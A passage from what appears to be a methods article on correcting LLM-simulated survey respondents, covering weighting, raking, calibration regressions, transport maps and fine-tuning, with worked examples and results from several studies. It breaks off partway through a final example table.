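Unlike improving the prompt, reweighting keeps the simulated respondents' answers and changes how much each respondent counts, so that the weighted sample has the same mix of people as the population. Pollsters weight nearly every survey of people because some groups respond more readily than others. Researchers who simulate respondents could avoid the problem by creating the right number of personas of each kind, but many take personas from a ready-made file or have a language model invent them, and then the mix may be wrong.

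### Two sources of error in a simulated mean

Survey statisticians divide a population into cells, which are groups such as women over 70 in Seoul. Let cell *j* make up a share *π*ⱼ of the population and *w*ⱼ of the simulated sample. Let *μ*ⱼ be the mean human answer in that cell and *ν*ⱼ the mean simulated answer. The error of the simulated mean is then

Σ *w*ⱼ*ν*ⱼ − Σ *π*ⱼ*μ*ⱼ.

Now add and subtract Σ *π*ⱼ*ν*ⱼ, the mean that the simulated answers would have if the mix of people were right. This splits the error in two:

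error = Σ (*w*ⱼ − *π*ⱼ) *ν*ⱼ + Σ *π*ⱼ (*ν*ⱼ − *μ*ⱼ).

The sum containing the difference in shares is the composition part, which comes from simulating the wrong mix of people. The sum containing the difference in means is the within-cell part, which comes from simulating the wrong answers for people in each cell. Weighting sets every *w*ⱼ equal to *π*ⱼ, which makes the composition part zero. It can't change the within-cell part, because that part doesn't contain *w*ⱼ.

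In an invented case, two groups vote on a proposal.

| | Group A | Group B | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the population | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Share of the simulated sample | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Human support | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Simulated support | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.58 |

The composition part is 0.1 × 0.7 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.03, and the within-cell part is 0.5 × 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0. With the right weights, the simulated total is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55, which is correct. But simulated support is off by 10 points in each group, and the gap between the groups is 30 points instead of 10. Someone who checked only the total would think that weighting had fixed the simulation.

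The total was correct because the errors in the two groups happened to cancel. If simulated support in group B were 0.6 instead of 0.4, the unweighted total would be 0.66. Weighting would lower it to 0.65, leaving an error of 10 points.

Weighting can even make a total less accurate. Hou and Wang (2026), in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*, give an example with two equally large groups, in which 30% and 70% of people agree with a statement. The simulation puts 70% of its respondents in the less favourable group and overstates agreement by 10 points in both. These errors nearly cancel, so the unweighted total is 52%, against a true figure of 50%. With the correct weights it is 60%. If weighting moves a total away from a known human figure, this does not show that the weights are wrong, because the incorrect mix of respondents may have been offsetting errors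 in their answers.

Hou and Wang also note that the split depends on whether the difference in shares is multiplied by the simulated or the human means. Using the human means would divide the 3 points of error in the first example into 1 point from composition and 2 from within the cells. The version above, with simulated means, is the useful one for predicting the effect of weighting, because weighting doesn't change those means.

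### Cell poststratification and raking

Cell poststratification gives every respondent in a cell the weight *π*ⱼ/*w*ⱼ, the cell's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. In the example, members of group A get a weight of 0.5/0.6 = 0.83 and members of group B get 0.5/0.4 = 1.25. The method requires a population share and at least one simulated respondent for every cell.

Unequal weights make an estimate noisier, because it depends more heavily on some respondents than on others. If respondent *i* has weight *g*ᵢ, the effective sample size after weighting is

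*n*_eff = (Σ *g*ᵢ)² / Σ *g*ᵢ².

In the example, the 1,000 simulated respondents have an effective sample size of 1,000² / (600 × 0.833² + 400 × 1.25²) = 960, a loss of 4%. Generating more answers easily makes up for that. But the effective sample size only describes random variation among simulated answers, so these 960 respondents are not equivalent to 960 people. Hou and Wang consider a case where the true share is 45% and the simulation produces that answer 50% of the time. They calculate that a nominal 95% confidence interval contains the true share 81% of the time with 100 simulated respondents but only 11% of the time with 1,000, because the interval narrows around the wrong number.

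Official statistics often give the totals for each characteristic but not for every combination of characteristics. Raking needs only the totals for each characteristic. It adjusts the weights to match one characteristic, then the next. Because each adjustment slightly disturbs the others, it repeats the cycle until all the totals match.

Suppose a simulated sample of 100 respondents has too many men and too many people under 50, when sex and age group should each be split evenly.

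| Weighted number | Men under 50 | Men 50 and over | Women under 50 | Women 50 and over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| After matching sex | 33.3 | 16.7 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| After matching age | 28.6 | 20.0 | 21.4 | 30.0 |
| After matching sex again | 29.4 | 20.6 | 20.8 | 29.2 |
| End | 29.3 | 20.7 | 20.7 | 29.3 |

The first step multiplies the men's weights by 50/60 and the women's by 50/40. The second step multiplies the weights of everyone under 50 by 50/58.3 and those of everyone else by 50/41.7. After three steps the result is close to the final one.

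The totals for sex and age now match, but the individual cells may still be wrong. If each cell makes up 25% of the population, younger men and older women are each overrepresented by 4.3 percentage points. Raking can't correct this because it preserves the sample's original association between sex and age. At every step, the share of younger men times the share of older women is twice the share of older men times the share of younger women.

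This matters if the simulated answers depend on the combination of sex and age. Suppose 80% of simulated younger men and older women support a proposal, but only 40% of everyone else does. Total support after raking is 63.4%, while the correct mix would give 60%. Part of the composition error remains, but checking sex and age separately would not reveal it.

### One million Korean personas

In *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, Song and Hong (2026) checked how much such errors matter in a widely available file. The chip company NVIDIA released the file in April 2026. It describes one million invented Korean adults, with characteristics meant to reflect official statistics. Song and Hong sorted them into 204 cells by sex, six age groups and 17 provinces, and measured the total variation distance from several official counts, shown in the table in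 percentage points.

| Official statistic | Before raking | After raking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resident register, April 2026 | 1.81 | 0.73 |
| Resident register, January 2025 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Resident register, October 2024 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Census 2024, Korean nationals | 0.56 | 0.54 |

The share of any group made up of these cells is wrong by at most the distance. An error of 1.81 points is about the margin of error of a survey of 2,900 people, and an error of 0.56 points is about that of a survey of 30,000. A million records drawn at random from an official distribution would still be about 0.5 points away from it, so the personas match the 2024 census about as closely as random sampling allows.

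The file's mismatch is therefore three times as large against one official statistic as against another. One reason is that the population has changed since the file was made. People aged 70 and over make up 15.2% of the personas, the same as in the register of January 2025, but by April 2026 their share in the register had risen to 16.3%. A user who compared the file only with the newest register might conclude that the generator underrepresents old people, when it probably used older figures. The register itself changed by 1.60 points over those 15 months.

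The register and the census also cover different people. The register includes Koreans living abroad and excludes foreign residents, while the census counts people where they usually live and can include foreigners. In 2024 the personas were 0.56 points from the census of Korean nationals but 1.42 points from the census of everyone. The right choice depends on the research question. Korean election pollsters weight to the register, whereas a company selling to everyone in the country would want foreign residents in its target. NVIDIA doesn't state which tables and dates it used, so users have to make the comparison themselves.

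Raking made the choice of date less important. Across 19 monthly registers, the distance varied by 1.47 points before raking and by only 0.27 after raking to each month's totals. The adjustment barely reduced the effective sample size, which for April 2026 stayed above 99.8% of the original, with all weights between 0.91 and 1.09. Cell poststratification matched all 204 cells exactly, and the smallest cell had 246 personas. But using single years of age produced 2,754 cells, 25 of them empty, so a user would have to merge some cells before poststratifying.

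This result is favourable for the file but covers only three characteristics. Song and Hong mention an earlier audit that found worse matches for combinations the file's documentation lists as independent. They also caution that the 1.81 points limit the error in a survey answer only if the simulated people in each cell answer like the real ones, which they did not test.

### What remains once the demographics match

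*Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (Kim and Cho, 2026) did test the answers, using personas from the same file. Kim and Cho had Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash answer questions about digital services as about 8,000 of these personas, and had EXAONE, a Korean model from LG, answer as the same number. They weighted the answers to match the mix of sex and age in the Korea Media Panel Survey, a national survey with 8,693 interviewees in 2024.

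With sex and age matched, the average error over eight yes-or-no questions was 17.0 points for Gemini and 13.8 for EXAONE. On the 2025 survey, the errors were 19.4 and 15.2 points. Sampling error in the human survey was below 1 point per question, so it explains little of the difference between simulated and human answers. Differences in education or occupation within a cell may contribute, but the errors are far larger than the distances that Song and Hong found between the personas and the population. Doudkin (2026), in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, likewise found that raking changed the average error by 0.15 points or less.

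The errors by age show how much the weights could change the result. Errors are in percentage points, and a positive error means that the simulation overstates use of the service in 2024.

| | 20s | 30s | 40s | 50s | 60s | 70 and over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generative AI, Gemini | +47 | +37 | +29 | +13 | +4 | +2 |
| Generative AI, EXAONE | +28 | +27 | +28 | +19 | +13 | +10 |
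| Video streaming, Gemini | +1 | −3 | −11 | −40 | −64 | −40 |
| Video streaming, EXAONE | −4 | −8 | −11 | −12 | −15 | +21 |
| Messenger, Gemini | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +6 | +23 |
| Messenger, EXAONE | −10 | −17 | −24 | −33 | −41 | −16 |

Gemini's answers follow a stereotype that digital services are for the young, except in the case of messaging. It overstates use of generative AI at every age, so its total is too high even with exactly the right mix of ages. For streaming, its total falls further below the true figure as the sample gives more weight to people in their sixties. Across the 14 cells of sex and age, the average error was 18.3 points for Gemini and 15.1 for EXAONE. Predicting the national average for every cell would have given an average error of 11.6 points, so the simulated differences between groups increased the error overall, as in Ratto's surveys. Part of the error for teenagers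 arises because the file has no one under 19, but excluding teenagers hardly changes the averages.

Some of the error may have come from the date of the survey. In 2024, 13.7% of people surveyed had used generative AI, while the simulations gave 40% and 37%. A year later, the surveyed share had risen to 31.6%, and the same simulated answers were off by 7 and 5 points. But the simulations also understated the use of short videos, and that gap was wider when compared with the newer survey.

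The wording of the question explains part of that gap. The survey asks about a "short-form OTT service", and in Korea OTT suggests subscription streaming such as Netflix. When Kim and Cho named YouTube Shorts, Instagram Reels and TikTok instead, Gemini's figure rose from 32% to 77%, even though the personas, and so the demographic mix, were the same. They didn't try both wordings on people, so it's unclear whether people would react as strongly.

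Kim and Cho then corrected the simulation with real answers. They used 30% of the survey's respondents, 2,598 people, to estimate how the simulation's error varied with age and sex, and subtracted the estimated error. On the other 70%, the average error in the cells fell to 4.9 points for Gemini and 4.4 for EXAONE, but the 2,598 real answers alone gave an error of only 3.6 points. With a few hundred real answers or fewer, the corrected simulation did better than the best human-only method, by at most 2.3 points. The correction also worked poorly on the 2025 simulation, where it left errors of 12.0 and 13.1 points, while reusing the human results from 2024 would have given 6.7.

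### Weighting on known answers

Weighting reduces bias more when it uses characteristics that strongly predict the answer. Song and Hong cite a simulation of Korean election polls in which weighting by region, sex and age barely reduced the bias. Attitudes and past behaviour often predict an opinion better than age does, so a researcher might weight on a calibration item, which is a question whose human answers are known.

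Suppose 60% of people trust the government, but 80% of simulated respondents do. To correct for this, trusting respondents get a weight of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 and the others get 0.4/0.2 = 2. Suppose also that 70% of people who trust the government support a proposal, as do 30% of those who don't, so total support is 54%. The weighted estimate of support depends on how trust and support are related in the simulation.

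| Simulated support, trusting / not trusting | Unweighted total | Weighted total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% / 30%, as among people | 62% | 54% |
| 90% / 10%, exaggerated | 74% | 58% |
| 50% / 90%, reversed | 58% | 66% |

Weighting removes the whole error if the simulated relationship between trust and support is right, and most of it if the relationship is merely too strong. If the relationship has the wrong sign, weighting increases the error from 4 points to 12. Roughly 15% of the relationships that Bisbee and colleagues examined with an older model had the wrong sign. The weights guarantee a perfect match on trust, so that match is not evidence that the estimate of support has improved. Testing for improvement requires a held-out item.

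Researchers can also weight personas by whole sets of answers. The method in *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation (2025)* estimates how common a persona's set of answers is among people and among the personas, then divides the first by the second to get that persona's weight. If 6% of people but only 2% of personas give a certain set of answers, each persona with that set gets a weight of 3. The method then selects personas with high weights and matches them more closely to individual human records, changing as little as possible overall.

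Unlike weights based on separate totals, these weights use information about which answers occur together. They are also more likely to overfit, that is, to fit chance features of the human sample that would not recur in another one. Fourteen questions with seven options each allow about 678 billion combinations, so in a sample of several hundred people almost everyone's combination is unique. The estimated frequencies then depend heavily on how the researcher smooths the data, and a persona that resembles a few unusual people can receive a very large weight.

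A low effective sample size shows that a few personas dominate the weighted results. If 10 of 1,000 personas each get a weight of 50 and the other 990 share the remaining half of the total weight equally, the effective sample size is only 40. Those 10 personas then account for half the weight in every result, including results on questions not used in the weighting. Limiting the largest weights reduces this problem but makes the match less exact.

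Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, tested weights based only on the separate totals of each answer. They used a US survey with 14 political questions and compared the correlations between simulated answers with those between human answers. They measured the gap as the square root of the summed squared differences over all 91 pairs of questions. Reweighting raised it from 1.65 to 1.67 for the model Qwen and from 2.64 to 2.66 for Gemma. Two separate human samples differed by 1.10. The typical difference per pair was about 0.17 for Qwen, 0.28 for Gemma and 0.12 between the human samples.

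The weighted and unweighted versions both received a further correction that matched the answer shares within each party, so comparing them can't show how much the weights alone would have improved the shares. It does show that the weights didn't help with the correlations. Raking has a similar problem, because separate totals for sex and age contain no information about how the two are related.

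### Empty categories

However a researcher chooses the weights, they only increase or reduce the influence of answers that someone in the simulated sample gave. In the five-point example from the beginning, the scores 1 and 5, which 10% and 15% of people chose, therefore stay empty. The other three scores must then add up to 100% in the simulation, while they add up to 75% among people. The total variation distance is therefore at least

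½ × (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.25) = 0.25.

In general, it can never fall below the share of people who chose the empty categories.

Without weights the distance was 0.35, and reweighting could reduce it to the minimum of 0.25. This would take weights of 2.5 for respondents who answered 2, 0.73 for those who answered 3 and 1 for those who answered 4, which would change the three shares to 25%, 40% and 35%. But finding these weights requires the human distribution, and demographic weights would match them only by chance.

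Weights also cannot restore the missing spread. With only the scores 2, 3 and 4 available, the standard deviation can be at most 1, compared with 1.19 among people. Reaching 1 would require putting half of the weight on 2, half on 4 and none on 3, which would increase the total variation distance to 0.55 because 3 is the most common human answer.

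## Matching simulated distributions to human ones

Weights can't create an answer that no simulated respondent gave, but changing the answers can. In distributional matching, a researcher learns how to change them from calibration items, which are questions that people have already answered. The researcher compares the simulated and human distributions for these items, finds a rule that turns the simulated distributions into the human ones, and applies it to new questions. The rule can be a regression, a map that moves answers along the scale, or a fine-tuned language model. It works only if the simulation makes similar errors on the new questions, which nobody can guarantee.

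### Regression on answer shares

A simple regression treats each answer option as one data point, with a simulated share *q* and a human share *p*. The five-point item about value for money gives five points: (0, 0.10), (0.10, 0.20), (0.55, 0.30), (0.35, 0.25) and (0, 0.15). The straight line that fits them best is

*p* ≈ 0.138 + 0.309 × *q*.

For a new question, the researcher puts each option's simulated share into the formula and divides the results by their sum, so that they add up to 1.

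On the five-point item, the fitted line gives shares of 0.138, 0.169, 0.308, 0.246 and 0.138. The total variation distance falls from 0.35 to 0.05, and no category is left empty. The correction is still crude. It is equivalent to mixing 31% of the simulated distribution with 69% of a uniform distribution, so it mostly flattens an answer pattern that was too concentrated. Scores 1 and 5 both had a simulated share of zero, so any regression that uses only the simulated shares would give them the same corrected share, although more people chose 5.

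*Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of correction on 92 questions: 14 from a global survey about science and health, 38 from US opinion polls and 40 from the World Values Survey, which covers dozens of countries. Fifteen models answered for groups such as women, conservatives or South Americans, with and without the group named in the prompt. The models either stated a probability for each option or gave five single answers, in response to one prompt or to five paraphrases of it.

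Each combination of survey, model, answer format and prompt type had its own regression, 270 in all. Each regression used 80% of the questions for fitting, 10% for choosing its settings and 10% for testing, so it was tested only on questions that had not been used to fit or tune it.

The measure, opinion alignment, is 100% minus the Wasserstein distance as a percentage of the scale's length. The correction raised alignment by 16.3 points on average and improved it in 94.8% of the combinations. In the other 5.2%, alignment fell by 4.1 points on average. The table shows averages for the leading model of each of five developers.

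| Answer format | Group not named: before | after | Group named: before | after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five answers, paraphrased prompts | 64.1% | 84.6% | 66.4% | 84.8% |
| Five answers, same prompt | 64.0% | 84.6% | 64.0% | 84.7% |
| Stated probabilities | 80.1% | 85.1% | 81.1% | 86.2% |

Most of the gain comes from the two formats with single answers. Five answers can only produce shares in steps of 20%, and models tend to repeat the same answer, so these distributions are far too concentrated before correction. Stated probabilities scored much better before correction and gained only about 5 points. Even the corrected scores don't rule out serious errors, since the uncorrected five-point item, with its two empty categories, would score 87.5%.

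The correction can also improve the score without using the simulated answers. On the World Values Survey, without the group in the prompt, nine of the 15 combinations of leading model and format scored exactly 80.3% after correction, though they had ranged from 46.5% to 75.3% before. Claude, Llama and Mistral also had identical corrected scores for each of three income groups. Most likely, the regressions gave every option the same share regardless of the simulated shares. Kambhatla and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters less after calibration, but in these cases it probably didn't matter at all.

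This would also help to explain why the regressions needed so little data, since a few examples are enough to learn that a model is too confident. The error usually levelled off after 1 to 10 examples, where an example is one group's answers to one question. When Kambhatla and colleagues put five such examples into the prompt instead, the results improved less consistently. When fitted on two of the surveys and tested on the third, the regressions still improved alignment in 85.5% to 92.8% of cases, depending on the survey.

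However, a single regression can't suit every group. The table shows results for stated probabilities when the prompt doesn't mention the group.

| Region | Five models: before | after | Claude 3.5: before | after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Australia and New Zealand | 85.6% | 82.6% | 82.3% | 79.7% |
| Northern Europe | 86.2% | 84.1% | 82.8% | 80.6% |
| Central Asia | 84.7% | 82.5% | 82.5% | 80.2% |
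| South America | 73.3% | 83.9% | 88.9% | 89.5% |
| Central Africa | 69.7% | 81.1% | 85.5% | 87.7% |

The correction mostly helped regions that the models had represented badly and worsened the results for some that they had represented well. The averages also depend heavily on OLMo, a small model whose alignment for Central Africa rose from 38% to 79%. For Claude, the correction reduced alignment in 12 of the 18 regions. With only four to six test examples per group, few of these differences are statistically significant, but they justify checking the groups separately before applying a correction that improves the average.

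### Using every simulated answer

A regression can also use more than one number from the simulation. *LLM human response alignment via multi-sample debiasing* (Jiang and Liu, 2026) used the full list of simulated respondents' answers as input, together with a numerical representation of the question's wording. Two lists such as 3, 3, 3, 3 and 1, 5, 1, 5 have the same mean, but the second may be a sign that human respondents disagree too. Because each persona keeps its own position in the list, the regression can learn to rely more on some personas than on others.

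They prove that the full list can never be worse in principle. If *m*_V is the best possible prediction from the list and *m*_S the best possible prediction from any summary of it, using the summary adds

E[(*m*_V − *m*_S)²] ≥ 0

to the expected squared error. In practice, nobody has the best possible prediction. A regression fitted to a few dozen questions may do worse with 50 inputs than with one, so the theorem can't replace a test.

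Jiang and Liu tested the method on rating questions from a US panel, opinion questions from Pew and multiple-choice maths questions for schoolchildren. They fitted the regression on 80% of the questions and predicted the average human answer to the rest. GPT-4o simulated the answers using 50 personas. The table gives the average error in hundredths of a scale point.

| Input | US panel | Pew | Maths |
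| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated mean, no correction | 62.0 | 62.1 | 61.7 |
| Question wording only | 67.4 | 46.8 | 38.4 |
| Wording and one simulated answer | 62.5 | 44.3 | 36.2 |
| Wording and simulated mean | 57.2 | 35.5 | 30.7 |
| Wording and all 50 answers | 34.7 | 30.5 | 25.6 |

The full list gave the smallest error every time, but for the Pew and maths questions, much of the improvement required no simulated answers. This is even clearer in a second test, where Jiang and Liu predicted individuals' answers. For the maths questions, the error fell from 34.5 to 10.5 with only information about the question and the pupils, and to 10.1 with simulated answers from eight models. Nearly all of the 71% reduction they report therefore comes from the human data.

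The method is also better suited to averages than to score distributions. A regression that minimises squared error predicts the expected answer, so if half of a group of similar people answer 1 and half answer 5, it predicts 3 for everyone in the group. For four questions with seven-point scales, the Wasserstein distance between predicted and human answers ranged from 0.52 to 0.95 points, which is smaller than the 0.65 to 1.04 with the simulated mean but still large.

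### A monotone transport map

A transport map specifies where the answers on each point of the scale should move. A monotone map keeps them in order, so a simulated respondent who scored higher than another never ends up lower, though respondents with the same score may be randomly split between different scores.

Building one for the five-point item starts with ranking the simulated respondents and the people separately, from lowest score to highest. The lowest 10% of people answered 1 and the lowest 10% of simulated respondents answered 2, so every simulated 2 becomes a 1. The next 55% of simulated respondents answered 3. They match the 20% of people who answered 2, the 30% who answered 3 and one fifth of the 25% who answered 4 (5% of people). So 20/55 of the simulated 3s become 2s, 30/55 stay 3s and 5/55 become 4s. The last 35% of simulated respondents are split in the same way.

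| Simulated score | Becomes 1 | Becomes 2 | Becomes 3 | Becomes 4 | Becomes 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.364 | 0.545 | 0.091 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.571 | 0.429 |

The corrected distribution matches the human one exactly, and both empty categories have the right share. This fit is no evidence that the map works, because the same procedure can match any distribution to any other. We next apply the map to a second invented item.

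| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humans | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 2.84 | 1.12 |
| Simulation | 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 | 2.90 | 0.70 |
| After the map | 0.300 | 0.182 | 0.273 | 0.160 | 0.086 | 2.55 | 1.30 |

The total variation distance falls only from 0.20 to 0.19. The error in the mean grows from 0.06 to 0.29, and the spread is now too large instead of too small. The main problem is the first row of the map, which turns every simulated 2 into a 1. That was right when 10% of simulated answers were 2, but not when 30% were. The map also has no rule for a simulated 1 or 5, because neither occurred in the calibration item.

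The regression line, fitted to the same single item, would reduce the distance on the new item to 0.08. It does better here because it has only two parameters and so can't reproduce every peculiarity of one question. Fitting the map to many calibration items together would make it more stable, but it would match each item less exactly.

Bang and colleagues avoid the problem of transfer by fitting a separate map for each question, using human answer shares from a different half of the survey's respondents. Each persona has a probability for every option, and the map moves these probabilities along the scale. The maps can also be fitted separately for Democrats, independents and Republicans, which removes the exaggerated gap between the parties. The method produces a simulated population with known answer shares, for studying how opinions go together or how people react to a news story, but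 it doesn't predict how people would answer a new question. To test such reactions, they fitted the maps only to the simulated respondents who had seen no story and applied them unchanged to the others, so that the maps couldn't create or erase an effect.

The maps also make personas less consistent. In the five-point example, a persona that always answered 3 now gets a 2, 3 or 4 at random. If asked twice, it would give the same answer only 0.364² + 0.545² + 0.091² = 44% of the time. Bang and colleagues found that in 16 of 36 comparisons, standard personas couldn't reach 90% of human consistency after the mapping, even when the researchers first made the personas' answers as predictable as they could.

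### Fine-tuning on survey distributions

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on examples of a task, in this case survey questions paired with the share of people who chose each option. Much of the later work started from *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

Their prompt names a country, asks how someone from there would answer a question, and lists the options as A, B, C and so on. Before a language model writes a word, it calculates a score *z* for every possible next one. Taking only the scores of the option letters, the predicted share of option *k* is

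*q*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σ exp(*z*ⱼ).

Training then adjusts the model to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the human shares:

loss = Σ *p*ₖ ln(*p*ₖ/*q*ₖ).

This loss is zero if the distributions match, and it penalises missing answers heavily. If 15% of people choose an option and the model gives it 1%, that option contributes 0.15 × ln(15) = 0.41. At 5%, it would contribute only 0.16. The loss grows without limit as *q*ₖ approaches zero, so training discourages empty categories.

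Cao and colleagues trained seven models on the World Values Survey, using 150 questions and 46 countries. The table shows results for one of them, Llama 3 8B Instruct. The scores are one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so higher is better. In the last column, the prompt named a random country instead of the right one.

| Test | Before | After | After, random country |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
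| New questions, countries from the training | 0.585 | 0.777 | 0.756 |
| Questions from the training, new African countries | 0.650 | 0.881 | 0.826 |
| New questions, new African countries | 0.589 | 0.783 | 0.751 |

Predicting answers to new questions was much harder than predicting answers from new countries. This makes sense, because a model given 46 countries' answers to a question can estimate a 47th country's answers well. But anyone who simulates surveys instead of asking people will mostly want answers to new questions.

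On new questions, the model kept 89% of its improvement even when the prompt named a randomly chosen wrong country. It had therefore mostly learned what survey answers usually look like anywhere, and little about the country in question. Cao and colleagues correctly emphasise that the country in the prompt affected the trained models more than the untrained ones, but all the models' answers still varied less between countries than people's do.

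The starting model made little difference, as with the regressions. The seven models' average scores ranged from 0.613 to 0.765 before training and from 0.801 to 0.826 after it. Training also helped on a different survey, Pew's Global Attitudes Survey, where Llama's score rose from 0.617 to 0.767 in one set of countries. There it identified the most popular answer 56% of the time, up from 47%. Cao and colleagues advise against relying on such models for survey distributions, because even the best ones made systematic errors.

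### Learning the differences between groups

A model that perfectly reproduces the small survey it was trained on also reproduces that survey's sampling error, so the researcher could have used the survey directly. In *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, Huang, Li and Shao (2025) therefore use the training sample as a baseline and try to beat it.

Their method has two stages. The first is ordinary fine-tuning on the distribution of each group, where a group is a combination such as older women in cities with low trust in parties. (The printed loss has *p* and *q* exchanged, which reduces the penalty for giving an answer too little probability.) Many of these groups contain few people, so their observed distributions are unreliable.

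The second stage uses larger groups to improve the estimates for smaller ones:

1. Find pairs of groups that differ in only one characteristic, for example living in a city or in the country.
2. Compare the predicted scores at the same rank in both groups, such as the score that marks off the lowest 10%. Pooling all pairs with the same difference gives a stable estimate of how the distribution shifts between countryside and city.
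3. Apply this shift to the predicted distribution of the larger group in a pair, which gives a target for the smaller group.
4. Train the model to bring the smaller group's distribution closer to that target.

This works best if a characteristic has the same effect in every group. Suppose city life makes young people more favourable to a proposal and old people less favourable. The pooled shift would be close to zero, and the training would wrongly make the simulated answers of city and country dwellers more alike in both age groups. Huang and colleagues' theory assumes that characteristics are independent, but they found that the method also worked when the characteristics were correlated.

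The first test used 20 questions from each of five surveys and compared the predictions of models trained on 1,000 to 4,000 respondents with the full survey results. The sample's average Wasserstein distance from the full results was 0.135. For a small Qwen model, the distance was 0.808 without training, 0.121 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.106 after Distribution Shift Alignment. Distribution Shift Alignment was closer than the sample to the full results in 94% to 99% of the groups, depending on the survey, compared with 48% to 63% for ordinary fine-tuning.

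Huang and colleagues estimate that their method needs 53% to 69% fewer human answers for the same accuracy. These averages imply a smaller reduction of 38%, because sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so reducing the error from 0.135 to 0.106 would normally take about 1.6 times as many people. The reduction may have been larger at other sample sizes, but the method helped little with very large samples.

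The second test used three test sets from Cao and colleagues: new questions in the training countries, training questions in new African countries, and new questions in new African countries. The table shows the Wasserstein distance for the largest model, Qwen3-32B.

| Test | No training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Distribution Shift Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New questions | 0.088 | 0.062 | 0.051 |
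| New countries | 0.105 | 0.067 | 0.062 |
| Both new | 0.101 | 0.073 | 0.069 |

Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the second stage reduced the error by 18% on new questions, but by only 7% on new countries and 5% when both were new. Huang and colleagues suggest that the group differences the model learned in one population may not hold in another.

### Correct shares and wrong correlations

All of these methods adjust each question separately, so the correlations between questions can still be wrong. In an extreme case from *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (Huang, Li and Shao, 2026), half of a population answers yes to two questions and the other half answers no to both, while half of the simulated respondents answer yes only to the first question and the other half only to the second. The simulation matches the share of yes answers to each question, but no simulated respondent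 gives a pair of answers that a real person gave.

The shares contain too little information to rule this out. For 12 questions with four options each, 36 numbers determine all the shares, but there are almost 17 million ways to fill in the questionnaire. The shares leave the frequency of nearly all of these undetermined.

Bang and colleagues found that matching the human answer shares left most of the excess correlation between simulated opinions. Before any correction, opinions on unrelated issues such as climate policy and veterans' health care were 1.73 times as strongly correlated among Qwen's personas as among people, and 2.80 times among Gemma's. After monotone maps had matched the shares for every question, the figures were still 1.54 and 2.43, because these maps keep the personas in order, so those at the liberal end of every question stay there. The researchers also drew each answer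 at random from the human shares within each party, without a language model. The shares were right, but the correlations were only half as strong as among people.

Their remedy is to change the personas before mapping the shares. Each persona receives a level of interest in politics, a set of personal values, and opinions on particular issues that differ from its party's. Personas with little interest in politics differ from their party more often. They compared these personas with others that were equally consistent when asked twice, because random answers also weaken correlations but don't make personas more realistic. At 90% of human consistency, the error in the correlations was 1.65 for Qwen, compared with 2.15 for the best alternative and 1.10 between two human samples. The new personas closed about half of the gap between the best alternative and the human samples.

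*Beyond the Mean* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also shows, in a small-sample test, that shares and relationships can improve separately. The test used data from 2020, when 1,466 South Koreans rated the accuracy of 36 claims about COVID-19, half of them false. A person's discernment is their average rating of the true claims minus their average rating of the false ones. Choi and colleagues used a pilot sample of 74 people to help models predict the responses of the other 1,392, given each person's characteristics.

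The first column of results is the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and human distributions of discernment. The second compares how strongly discernment correlated with 12 characteristics in the simulated and human data, where 1 means perfect agreement. The third is the correlation between simulated and actual individuals.

| Method | Distribution (lower is better) | Relationships | Individuals |
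| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt, all claims at once | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| Prompt, one claim at a time | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Prompt with five pilot respondents, all claims at once | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Fine-tuning, model writes its answer | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| Fine-tuning, model gives probabilities | 0.17 | 0.85 | 0.37 |

Adding five pilot respondents to the prompt that contained all the claims cut the error in the distribution by two thirds but made the relationships slightly less accurate. Fine-tuning did best on all three measures, but only with an extra output layer that assigned a probability to each option. Fine-tuning the same model on the same 74 people achieved little when it wrote out its answers. The version with the extra layer still exaggerated the relationships by 28% on average. These results come from one pilot sample, and another 74 people might have produced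 a different ranking. Choi and colleagues also tried rectification, which corrects an estimate using the model's measured error on real respondents.

### Projecting whole questionnaires onto predicted shares

Huang and colleagues' method for whole questionnaires, FullRespondent-LLM, trains one model to predict the share of each answer and another to learn how answers combine. The first model is trained on single questions. The second is trained on complete questionnaires from real people and learns to fill them in one answer at a time, taking the earlier answers into account. The order of the questions changes at random during training, so the model doesn't depend on a particular order.

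The second model then generates 16 complete questionnaires for each simulated respondent. A final step reweights these questionnaires until the share of every answer matches the first model's prediction. This step uses raking, the method pollsters use to match totals for age and sex, with the predicted answer shares as the totals. Drawing questionnaires according to their weights produces the final sample. No answers change, so every questionnaire keeps the combination the second model gave it.

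In an invented case, the second model produces 60% yes on each of two questions, while the first predicts 50%.

| Answers | Generated share | Weight | Final share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes, yes | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.397 |
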